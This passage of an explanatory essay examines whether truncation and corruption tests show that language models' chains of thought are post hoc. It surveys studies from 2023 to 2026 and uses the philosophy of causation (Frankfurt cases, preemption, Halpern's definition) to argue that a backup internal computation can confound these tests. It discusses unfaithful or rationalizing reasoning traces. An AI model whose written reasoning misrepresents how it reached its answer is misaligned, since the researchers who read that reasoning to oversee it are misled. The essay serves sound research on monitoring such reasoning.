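# Backup computation as a confound in truncation and corruption tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness

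## What do truncation and corruption tests measure, and what were they taken to show?

Truncation tests and corruption tests are experiments on the reasoning a language model writes before it answers a question. In a truncation test, a researcher cuts the reasoning short, or removes it, and asks for the answer at once. In a corruption test, the researcher puts an error into the reasoning and sees whether the answer changes. The answer often stays the same, and many researchers have concluded that the model wrote the reasoning to fit an answer it had already reached. That conclusion matters because developers and safety researchers read the reasoning to check how a model arrived at its answer.

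Another objection to the conclusion is that the model may have had a second method of reaching the same answer, which it used only because the experiment had disabled the first. The unchanged answer would then be good evidence that the second method exists, but we could infer little from it about how the model reached its answer in the ordinary run.

### From question to answer

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The network's depth limits how many sequential steps of computation it can do in one pass. The model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, because every later pass takes them as input.

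A chain of thought (here, "the chain") is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Earlier models wrote one when a user asked them to think step by step. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, learn to write one in training, often using thousands of tokens in a separate thinking block.

The answer comes after the chain, but this does not mean that it comes from the chain. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, write the whole process as a product of probabilities, which in condensed form is

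$$P(c, a \mid q) = P(c \mid q) \cdot P(a \mid q, c)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is the chain and $a$ is the answer. The last factor, the probability of the answer, depends on both $q$ and $c$ because the question is still in the text when the model answers. Cutting the chain shortens $c$ but leaves $q$ unchanged.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths from the prompt to the answer. The text route runs through the content of the chain of thought, while the direct route runs through the model's internal processing without using that content. Both routes can be available in the same run.

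A chain is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer, and post hoc if the model wrote it after the answer was already settled. Because faithfulness concerns accuracy and being post hoc concerns timing, drawing a conclusion about one from the other requires further argument.

### The tests of 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, designed the tests that much of the later work builds on (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). They mainly tested a 175-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to be a helpful assistant, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they sampled 100 chains of thought. The chains were short by today's standards, averaging four sentences, and 89 percent had between three and six.

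One of their items, from a set of algebra word problems called AQuA, is about an invented people, the Huhulians. Thirty percent of Huhulians own at least one television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The question asks what percent of Huhulians own at least four, and the options are 0.084, 24, 4.67, 7.2 and 15.6 percent. The model's chain has four sentences. The first two restate the question, the third multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2 percent, and the last names option D. A new user turn then asks for the single most likely answer. The researchers supply the start of the model's reply, up to the bracket before the letter, so the next token is the answer. They read off the probability of each option.

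For the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues made shortened versions of each chain by cutting it off after each sentence. The Huhulian chain gives an empty version, versions with the first one, two and three sentences, and the original. They asked the model the same final question after each version. The match rate is the share of answers that were the same as the answer with the complete chain.

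When the chain is cut to two sentences or fewer, it contains no arithmetic, so a model that still picks D has either guessed or done the multiplication internally. With three sentences, the chain already contains the figure of 7.2 percent, so picking D is very weak evidence of internal computation. To account for this, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) records, at every cut, how often the remaining text already contains the correct answer. High accuracy counts as a sign of unwritten reasoning only where that rate is low.

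Counting matches also hides any change too small to alter the top choice. *LIFT* (2025) uses a finer version of the test that compares log-probabilities. For a question $q$, a chain $r$ of $n$ steps and an answer $a$, the score for step $i$ is

$$s_i^{\text{trunc}} = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}),$$

which is the support the answer loses when step $i$ and everything after it disappear.

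In the corruption test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the chain so that it contains a mistake, and the original model continues the chain from there. In the Huhulian item, the altered sentence gave the second percentage as 20 instead of 24. The model calculated that 20 percent of 30 percent is 6 percent, found no such option, and chose C, 4.67 percent.

Lanham and colleagues use this example to illustrate the method, but it also shows a weakness they do not discuss. They observe that the model often picks the option closest to a result that is not on the list, and they cite this case. However, the closest option to 6 is 7.2, by a small margin. If the model had picked it, it would have returned to its original answer, D, and the test would have recorded no change even though the model had followed the false step all the way to its result. The corruption itself can also fail. Lanham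 and colleagues estimate that the inserted sentence contained a plausible mistake at least 80 percent of the time, so in up to a fifth of cases the model may have had little to react to.

Lanham and colleagues ran two further tests of whether a chain's benefit comes from something other than its readable content. They replaced the chain with strings of dots, to see whether the extra forward passes alone would help, and accuracy did not rise. They also had a model reword the chain without seeing the question, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information, and accuracy stayed about the same. These results make such explanations less likely, but they do not show how much a given answer depended on the readable content.

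### The score and the main results

To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues plotted the match rate against the share of the chain that the model had received, and measured the area over the curve. In symbols, let $m_n(x)$ be the match rate for chains of $n$ sentences when the model sees a fraction $x$ of the chain, and let $w_n$ be the share of chains that have $n$ sentences. Then

$$\text{AOC} = \sum_n w_n \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - m_n(x)\bigr)\, dx.$$

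A score of zero means that no cut changed an answer. A score of 1 is out of reach in practice, because a model that guesses among five options will still match its earlier answer about a fifth of the time. If the match rate is 40 percent with no chain and rises in a straight line to 100 percent with the full chain, the score is the area above that line, 0.3. For the corruption test, the horizontal axis is the share of the chain before the mistake. In both tests, Lanham and colleagues took a higher score to mean less post hoc reasoning.

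| Task | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) | Difference (points) | Score, truncation | Score, inserted mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA | 28 | 43 | +15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | +1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | +3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | +4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | +2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
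| ARC (Challenge) | 88 | 90 | +2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC (Easy) | 96 | 96 | +0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Scores vary widely across tasks. On AQuA, the answer with the complete chain differed from the answer with no chain more than 60 percent of the time. The match rate stayed low until the last two sentences, which is why the score is well above the 0.3 of the straight-line case. On ARC (Easy), a set of grade-school science questions, almost none of the researchers' changes to the chain affected the answer. Scores tend to be lower on tasks where accuracy without a chain is higher. On most tasks, the chain also mattered less to the 175-billion-parameter model than to the 13-billion-parameter one.

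How much the chain improved accuracy on a task was only weakly related to how much the answers depended on it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from the Chinese civil service examination, the chain added about one point of accuracy, yet the task had the second-highest dependence score in both tests. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a text, the chain made accuracy worse, yet the answers depended on it at least as much as they did on four tasks where it helped. Both results are possible because accuracy and dependence are different quantities. A chain can change many answers from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right, which leaves average accuracy almost unchanged.

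Inserting a mistake also scores higher than truncation in every row of the table, and two or three times as high on the easier tasks. After truncation, the model may be able to work out the missing reasoning from the question, whereas an inserted mistake adds a conflicting claim that the model has to continue from.

### Reasoning models

These results are from 2023, on a model whose chains were about four sentences long. In many experiments from 2025 and 2026, reasoning models kept much of their accuracy after losing a large part of the chain, even though they write far more and their answers might be expected to depend more on what they write.

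Han and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its chains averaged about 2,391 tokens. The researchers kept the first 75, 50 or 25 percent of each chain and added a sentence to the effect that the model had enough information and would now answer. Of the problems it had solved with the full chain, the model still solved over 90 percent with 75 percent of the chain, about three quarters with 50 percent, and nearly half with 25 percent. This is a match rate restricted to problems the model got right with the full chain. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), dropping the last segment of the chain removed 26.8 percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 92.6 percent, while dropping 67.4 percent of the tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6 percent.

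Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, looked for the shortest opening part of a chain that was enough for the model to give the right answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and three other reasoning models on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. On average, 61 to 93 percent of the steps came after that point. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step was enough for the median chain. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the share of unneeded steps was lower, between 46 and 85 percent.

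The search method inflates these percentages somewhat. It stops at the first step where the forced answer is right, even if the answer would have been wrong a few steps later. It also starts at one step, so a problem the model could have solved with no chain is counted as solved at the first step. As a check, Zhai and colleagues gave the same openings to an outside model, GPT-4o mini, and the superfluous share fell to between 31 and 60 percent. The drop was largest for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, at 57 to 60 points. They suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at reading its own style of reasoning, but the same gap would also appear if Qwen3 were better than GPT-4o mini at solving the problem from the question alone.

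Newer models show the same pattern on harder material. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, on five multiple-choice benchmarks and stopped their reasoning after a fixed number of tokens. Average accuracy was 53.4 percent with no chain, 65.5 percent after 500 tokens and 73.1 percent after 2,000, against 76.9 percent for the full run. These averages include runs that finished within the limit and so lost nothing. Accuracy was about 56 percent among the 6,500 runs cut short by a limit of 1,500 tokens, compared with 71.7 percent across all runs at that limit. The interrupted runs were probably also on harder questions, so truncation may not explain the whole difference.

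Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced models to answer after every sentence of the chain. On multiple-choice questions, the answer given with no chain stayed the same at every later point in 50 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the model. On problems with a numerical answer, it stayed the same in only 8 to 31 percent, so the title describes the multiple-choice results much better than the numerical ones.

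Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used a stricter design in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They discarded every chain whose question the model could answer correctly without the chain, then looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. This sentence came 13 to 23 percent of the way through the chain in Gemma 4 and 43 to 68 percent of the way through in gpt-oss-20b. They call the steps after this sentence epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effect on the answer.

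Their own corruption test gave less clear-cut results. On competition problems, they altered a share of the numbers either in the text up to and including the decisive sentence or in the text after it. With 20 percent of the numbers altered, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61 percent of runs when the errors were in the earlier text and in 95 percent when they were in the later text. With half altered, it did so in 27 and 72 percent. So although the model could do without the later text entirely, altering half of the numbers in it still changed more than a quarter of the answers.

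*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) gives a starker example, from Qwen3 models that answered questions about a set of documents. Deleting the step closest to the key supporting sentence made 5 to 16 percent of the right answers wrong. Replacing the answer in the chain with a wrong one did so for 40 to 64 percent, even though the models still had access to all the documents. The comparison is not exact, because the two edits change different parts of the chain. But someone who ran only the deletion test would have concluded that these models make little use of what they write. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that cutting the end of a chain affected answers less than inserting a wrong value did.

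Some corruptions of the chain change few answers. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026), false claims about parts of a molecule changed 1 to 11 percent of answers when they were in the chain, while corrupting the input changed 16 to 78 percent. At least for those claims, the models relied mostly on the question.

### How the researcher asks for the answer

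The phrase "the model gave the same answer" covers several procedures, and they leave the model different chances to work the answer out again.

The strictest truncation test demands the answer at once. The researcher closes the thinking block, writes the opening words of the answer, and lets the model supply only the rest. For a multiple-choice letter, that takes a single forward pass. Any new computation has to happen inside the network, which may have enough room for it, as it would for multiplying 0.24 by 0.3. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) notes that in earlier experiments models kept reasoning in the answer section after the cut. It prevented this by starting the answer with the box meant to hold the final result. Without a safeguard like this, a truncation test may only show that the model can write a second chain of thought.

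In the 2023 corruption test, the model continues the chain after the error, which gives it much more room to correct the mistake in the new text. Suppose the Huhulian chain had gone on to note that the question gives 24 percent, not 20, and had then arrived at 7.2. The answer would be unchanged, so the test would count the run as a sign of post hoc reasoning, even though the model would have reached its answer through a visible correction in the chain.

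Researchers interpret such recoveries in opposite ways. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) inserted flawed steps halfway through chains about whether to comply with a request. In easy cases the model's internal activity soon returned to its earlier course, which the paper treats as a sign that the chain was rationalization. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined cases where a corrupted chain ended in a wrong result but the model still gave the right final answer. To test whether the model had ignored the chain and solved the problem afresh, the researchers removed the question, leaving only the corrupted chain. The recoveries persisted, especially in larger models, so at least some of them must have drawn on the chain, whose undamaged parts can be enough to reconstruct the problem.

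Asking for the answer in a new turn makes the chain a document for the model to consult. Wang and colleagues did this with five of their seven models. They sent a fresh request with thinking switched off, included a full copy of the question, quoted the unfinished chain as the model's own reasoning so far, and limited the reply to 48 tokens. With a looser limit, the model could have solved the problem again in its reply. Lanham and colleagues also used a new turn, but they supplied the reply up to the bracket, so their model could not do this. For the other two models, Wang and colleagues closed the thinking block and asked for the answer at once. Forced answers did worse on those two models relative to a comparison system, but no model was tested with both procedures, so we can't tell from these data how much of the difference was due to the procedure.

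### The disputed inference

The argument from these tests to post hoc reasoning can be laid out in four lines.

1. The researcher altered the chain, and the answer did not change.
2. So the answer did not depend on the chain.
3. So the chain did not produce the answer.
4. So the chain was post hoc.

Few researchers spell out the full inference from an unchanged answer to post-hoc reasoning. Lanham and colleagues come close when they explain the truncation test, writing that if further steps no longer change the answer, "it stands to reason that the produced reasoning is post-hoc." Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, replaced text at steps where the answer already seemed settled, found accuracy unchanged, and concluded that the answer does not depend on much of this text. Others draw narrower conclusions. Zhai and colleagues distinguish whether the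 model still needs a step from whether generating it served no purpose, and claim to have measured only the former. The chemistry paper describes its results as consistent with rationalization after the fact, but says they do not establish it for the chain as a whole.

The inference from line 1 to line 2 is the easiest to repair. The answer counterfactually depends on the chain if a different chain would have led to a different answer. Each alteration tests only one different chain, and the Qwen3 results show how much the choice of alteration can matter. Testing more alterations, of more kinds, would better support line 2.

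The step from line 3 to line 4 requires a premise about when the model settles on its answer. A chain would be idle but not post hoc if the model wrote it before settling on an answer, then ignored it and computed the answer from the question in the last forward pass.

Line 4 does not by itself show that the chain is unfaithful, though many readers have drawn that conclusion. Lanham and colleagues reject the inference themselves. A chain that is not post hoc may still be unfaithful, they write, "nor does being post-hoc exclude faithfulness." They think a chain has fewer ways to be unfaithful if it is not post hoc. They also name as a key limitation that they had no independent access to the model's internal reasoning, so they could not check any chain against it.

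The disputed step is from line 2, which is about dependence, to line 3, which is about production. Dependence relates the actual run to other runs that might have taken place, while production concerns only the actual run. In the Huhulian item, suppose that the model ordinarily reads 7.2 percent in the third sentence and picks D for that reason. When the researcher cuts the chain after the second sentence, the model can no longer read that figure, so it multiplies the two percentages internally and picks D again. Lines 1 and 2 are true of this cut, but line 3 is false, because in the ordinary run the answer came from the chain. The researcher would have recorded the same match if the model had ignored the third sentence from the start and done the multiplication internally both times.

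## How can something cause an outcome that would have happened anyway?

Philosophers have studied the difference between dependence and production for more than fifty years, mostly through examples in which a cause has a backup. The best-known example comes from a debate about moral responsibility.

### Black and Jones

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. He called this the principle of alternate possibilities, and most of his colleagues took it for granted.

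Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that, and he does it. Frankfurt describes several versions of Jones. One is so stubborn that the threat has no effect on him. Another panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts purely out of fear. A third would have given in to the threat, but acts on the decision he had already made. The decision, the threat and the action are the same in every version, so we can't tell from them what led Jones to act. Frankfurt concedes that it would be very hard to know what happened in the last version, and mentions that Jones might also have acted from two motives, each sufficient on its own.

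A threatened man can still refuse and accept the penalty, so Frankfurt built a case that rules this out. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal himself, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will step in and make sure that Jones decides on, and does, what Black wants. Frankfurt leaves the method open, and it could be a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. In fact, Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. A machine or a natural force could take Black's place.

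Frankfurt concludes that Jones is as morally responsible as he would have been without Black, even though he could not have done otherwise, and that the principle is therefore false. Frankfurt proposes instead that people are not responsible for an action if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise.

The argument relies on the claim that Black's readiness to intervene played no part in leading Jones to act, even though it made any other action impossible. Without it, Frankfurt says, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. So Jones's own reasons produced the action, but the action didn't depend on them, because Black would have made him do the same thing if they had favored a different action.

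The question about chains of thought requires only this causal point, which one can accept without accepting Frankfurt's view of responsibility. Even Kadri Vihvelin, a critic of Frankfurt, agrees with him about the bystander. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, she writes that it would be absurd to change one's mind about John Wilkes Booth's responsibility for killing Lincoln on learning that someone like Black had been standing by.

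### The prior sign

The main objection to Frankfurt concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to do. In a footnote, Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. David Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet argued that relying on a prior sign creates a dilemma. If the sign guarantees the decision, something had already settled the decision before Jones made it, and anyone who thinks that determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign is only a good indication, Jones could show the sign that keeps Black away and still decide otherwise, so he had an alternative.

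John Martin Fischer replies that the example only has to show that a lack of alternatives is not, by itself, what would make Jones blameless. It does not have to prove that responsibility is compatible with determinism. Determinism might undermine responsibility in some other way, but showing that would take a separate argument.

Alfred Mele and David Robb (1998) instead proposed a case with no such sign. A second process is already running in the agent's brain and will produce the decision at a set moment unless he makes it himself at that moment. He makes it himself, through deliberation that nothing earlier determined, and the second process has no effect. Critics doubt that one process could block the other as the case requires.

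*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* presents a related objection, known as the flicker of freedom. Black's device has to detect some early sign that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones controls whether he gives that sign, so he still has a very limited alternative.

These objections concern what Jones could have done and whether that was enough to make him responsible. At most, they show that his action depended on his decision slightly more than Frankfurt supposed. They would undermine the causal lesson only if every cause with a backup involved a sign or a free choice, but ordinary physical examples involve neither.

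### Preemption and overdetermination

In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) argued that, for two events that actually happened, $e$ depends causally on $c$ if $e$ would not have happened without $c$. He held that this dependence is enough for causation but not necessary. On his account, $c$ is a cause of $e$ if a series of events leads from $c$ to $e$ and each event depends on the one before.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) shows why Lewis needed the series. Two assassins, A and B, take aim at a dictator. A pulls her trigger, and B sees this and holds his fire. If A had not taken aim, B would have fired, so the death does not depend on A's taking aim. But A's bullet is in the air only because she took aim, and the death depends on that bullet because B has already given up. No such series leads from B's taking aim to the death. Lewis's account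 also gives the right result for Jones, provided Black stands down before Jones acts, because from then on the action depends on Jones's decision.

The assassins are a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and prevents a second cause that would otherwise have produced it from doing so. In overdetermination, both causes operate and either alone would have been enough, as when two fatal bullets strike at the same moment. Lewis thought overdetermination was a poor test for a theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about it.

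Removing causes one at a time does not distinguish the two patterns, because in both the dictator dies if either assassin acts alone and survives if neither does. The patterns differ in what happened between the aiming and the death.

Lewis's series does not help if the backup remains active until the last moment. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate, so if Suzy's rock had vanished at any point before impact, his would have shattered the bottle an instant later. The series therefore has no step on which the shattering depends. Lewis later revised his theory substantially in response to doubts about preemption.

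One way to restore dependence is to describe the outcome more finely. Lewis distinguishes the death that Socrates actually died from other deaths he might have died. Similarly, the particular shattering that Suzy's rock produced would not have occurred without her throw. But then almost anything that affects the details, such as a breeze that moves the rock slightly, becomes a cause of the shattering. The finer description also doesn't help when the data record only the coarse outcome, such as whether the bottle broke or which option a model chose.

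### Halpern's definition

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) instead describes a situation with variables and equations that give each variable's value in terms of the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value. In a model $M$ with background conditions $u$, the fact that $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions.

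1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in the actual situation.
2. For some set $W$ of other variables, with actual values $w^*$, and some alternative value $x'$, the outcome fails when $X$ changes to $x'$ and $W$ stays at $w^*$:

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w^*]\; \neg\varphi$$

3. If $X$ is a combination of variables, no smaller part of it meets these conditions.

We hold some other facts, $W$, as they actually were, change the candidate, and see whether the outcome changes. $W$ can be empty, so every case of ordinary dependence counts. This version allows $W$ to take only its actual values, whereas the earlier versions, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, also allowed others. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) say more generally that, given some fact that is actually true, the outcome would not have happened without the cause.

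For Suzy and Billy, let $ST$ and $BT$ stand for their throws, $SH$ and $BH$ for their rocks hitting the intact bottle, and $BS$ for the bottle shattering. The equations are

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH.$$

| Change | Held at its actual value | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
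| Suzy does not throw | Nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy does not throw | Billy's rock does not hit | No | No | No |
| Billy does not throw | Nothing | Yes | No | Yes |

If we hold nothing fixed, the bottle shatters whether or not Suzy throws. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle, and no actual fact we could hold fixed would make the shattering depend on his throw.

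Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, apply the same reasoning to a bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without looking at her score. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her. If she had had a better score, the bank would still have rejected her because she is a woman. So the rejection does not depend on either fact alone. But Alice did not actually fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender caused the rejection. In a large model, the number of sets of facts one might have to try grows exponentially, so Urbaniak and colleagues propose sampling these sets and calculating a graded score.

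Holding facts fixed can also isolate one of several routes from a cause to its effect. In an example from Halpern and Pass, an applicant's gender affects a loan decision through salary and through the lender's opinion of how reliable the applicant is. If we hold the lender's opinion at its actual value and change the applicant's gender, any change in the decision comes through salary.

Halpern's example of two sufficient causes is a forest fire. Lightning strikes ($L = 1$), an arsonist drops a match ($MD = 1$), and either would have been enough to start the fire, so $FF = L \vee MD$. If we take away the lightning, the match still starts the fire, and the only other fact we could hold fixed is that the arsonist dropped the match, which doesn't prevent it. The lightning alone is therefore not a cause, and neither is the match alone. Taking both away prevents the fire, so the cause is the combination,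 and Halpern calls each one part of a cause. He adds that when people speak of causes, they often mean parts of causes. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, a 2021 paper by Sander Beckers, records Halpern's suggestion to treat "cause" and "part of a cause" as synonyms. Even then, preemption still differs from overdetermination, because Billy's throw is not even part of a cause.

The result depends on which variables the model contains. If we leave out the two hits and write only $BS = ST \vee BT$, the model has the same form as the forest fire, and Suzy's and Billy's throws have the same causal status. Conversely, Halpern makes the lightning and the match differ by adding a variable for "match without lightning" and letting the fire depend on this variable and on the lightning. If we hold that variable at its actual value of 0 and take away the lightning, the fire does not start, so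 the lightning becomes a cause and the match is no longer part of any cause. Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because the choice of variables expresses what the modeller wants to know about the mechanism. But it also means that we cannot use the definition to discover which pattern is present, and have to establish by other means that Billy's rock did not hit.

The definition also gives a questionable verdict on switches. Suppose an engineer flips a switch to send a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. In a model with a variable for each track, we can hold fixed that the train did not take the left track, and then suppose that the engineer did not flip the switch. The train does not arrive, so under the definition flipping the switch caused the arrival. Halpern answers that we should give less weight to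 abnormal cases, such as a train failing to go left when the switch points left. That seems reasonable, but the verdict on Suzy also relies on an abnormal case, in which a well-aimed rock fails to hit with nothing in its way.

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, uses a poisoning example to raise a further problem. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, changing her dose alone would save Bob, so Jane is not part of a cause on Halpern's definition. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, saving Bob requires changing both doses, and Jane becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's role should not depend on options Julie did not take. He argues that we should treat a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was. By that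 standard, the possibility of a backup is not enough to show which cause operated.

### Leaving out the backup

Without Billy, the shattering would depend on Suzy's throw. Beckers (2025) builds a definition of actual causation on this idea in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*. He complains that philosophers have argued about how to ignore a backup but have rarely asked why it matters what would happen without the backup when it is in fact there. He answers that researchers are seldom certain of their causal model. A model with fewer connections may still be correct, and statements about actual causes help rule such models out.

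In his version of the rock-throwing case, Beckers removes the connection from Billy's hit to the bottle. The equation for the bottle then no longer settles what happens if Suzy's rock misses:

$$BS = 1 \text{ if } SH = 1, \qquad \text{otherwise } BS \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. Beckers in effect allows a simplification only if the remaining connections still guarantee what actually happened. We may not ignore Suzy's hit, because Billy's miss does not guarantee a broken bottle. Every permitted simplification cuts the path from Billy's throw to the bottle, so his throw is not a cause.

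The two definitions agree about Suzy and Billy but differ about the forest fire. The lightning and the match each guarantee the fire, even if we ignore the other. On Beckers's definition each is a cause by itself, while on Halpern's only the combination is. Unlike the debate about the prior sign, this disagreement affects the causal lesson when two routes both operate, though not when one preempts the other.

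### The mechanism that operated

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza apply a similar idea to responsibility. They hold fixed the mechanism that actually led to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and vary the reasons. They then ask whether someone using that mechanism would recognise good reasons to act differently and sometimes act on them. Jones's deliberation passes this test. Black's intervention would have replaced it with another mechanism, such as hypnosis, so the result of an intervention is no evidence about how Jones's deliberation works.

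The proposal requires a way to tell whether two mechanisms are the same. Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule and assume that each action has a natural candidate for the mechanism behind it. Telling the backup from the ordinary process is easy enough when the backup is another person, but much harder when the two share parts. That difficulty affects the causal question as well as the moral one.

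Michael Smith defends the principle of alternate possibilities by arguing that Jones could have done otherwise. Cohen and Handfield (2007), in *Finking Frankfurt*, explain his argument with the example of a glass that a sorcerer protects. If anything struck the glass, the sorcerer would instantly harden it, so it would not break. The glass still seems fragile as long as nothing strikes it. The sorcerer is a fink, something that would remove a disposition before it could take effect. A mask, such as an antidote to a poison, leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. Smith treats Black as a fink and argues that, because Black never acts, Jones stays responsive to reasons and therefore able to do otherwise.

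Cohen and Handfield accept this for outside interveners but not for backups inside the agent. Their example, also from Frankfurt, is a willing addict who takes a drug because she wants to, and so regularly that her craving never has to force her. If she stopped wanting the drug, the craving would make her take it anyway. To test whether she can refrain, they ask whether an exact copy of her, under the same laws of nature, would obviously be able to. A copy of Jones with no Black nearby would pass this test, but a copy of the addict would still be addicted. So she cannot refrain, in Smith's sense of ability, yet she seems as responsible as Jones. Other philosophers, including Randolph Clarke, think that finks can be internal.

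Neil Levy raises another problem in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*. He imagines an intervener who stands ready to help an agent do something, and argues that this helper can be relevant to what the agent is capable of even without stepping in. He therefore sees no principled reason to ignore Black when we ask what Jones is capable of.

These disputes matter for describing what the whole agent is able to do, and they would apply to a language model too, because its backup route would be internal. They do not change what caused the action. The addict takes the drug because of her own wish, not because of her craving, whether or not she is able to refrain.

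### What a belief rests on

Epistemologists ask a similar question about the reasons for which people hold their beliefs. Suppose prejudice leads a juror to believe that a defendant is guilty, but she has also heard testimony that would have convinced her even without the prejudice. On a simple causal view, her belief rests on the prejudice alone, so she has good reasons for the belief but does not hold it for those reasons.

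Marshall Swain took a more permissive view in *Reasons and Knowledge* (1981). He allowed a belief to rest on its actual causes and also on reasons like the testimony, which did not cause the belief but would have done so if the actual cause had been absent. He called such a reason a pseudo-overdeterminant, though the case is closer to preemption than to overdetermination.

His view has some appeal because the juror would still believe in the defendant's guilt, on good evidence, if she lost her prejudice. But on his view she also seems to get credit for weighing testimony that had no influence on her. Both sides can agree about what caused her belief while disagreeing about what should count as its basis. If we removed the juror's prejudice and found that she still believed in the defendant's guilt because of the testimony, we would have shown that the testimony was a basis for her belief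 in Swain's sense, but not that it was the reason she held the belief before.

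## Which causal arrangements in a model would leave its answer unchanged?

Halpern's definition separates preemption from overdetermination only if the causal model includes variables that differ between the two. A truncation test records the chain and the answer, which is like recording Suzy's throw and the broken bottle but not whose rock hit. If we add two variables, we can state the main explanations of an unchanged answer and see where their predictions differ.

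Let $Q$ be the question, $C$ the result that the chain supports, and $A$ the answer. Let $R$ be the internal result, meaning an answer that the model works out from the question without using what the chain says. If the model works out no such answer, $R$ is empty. In the Huhulian item, $C$ is option D once the chain gives 7.2 percent, and $R$ is also D if the network multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 internally. The possible causal links are

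$$Q \to R, \qquad Q \to C, \qquad R \to C, \qquad R \to A, \qquad C \to A.$$

The direct route is $Q \to R \to A$, and the text route is any path that ends in $C \to A$. There is no separate link from $Q$ to $A$ because anything the model takes from the question without using the chain belongs to $R$. This causal graph is crude, partly because it treats $R$ as one thing, although a network might work out an answer before the chain, during it, or only in the last forward pass.

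### Five arrangements

In the first case, the chain has no influence on the answer. The model writes the chain from the question, works out $R$ separately, and answers with $R$, so $A = R$. The chain and the answer will usually agree on easy questions, because both routes get them right. When the routes disagree, the answer contradicts the chain.

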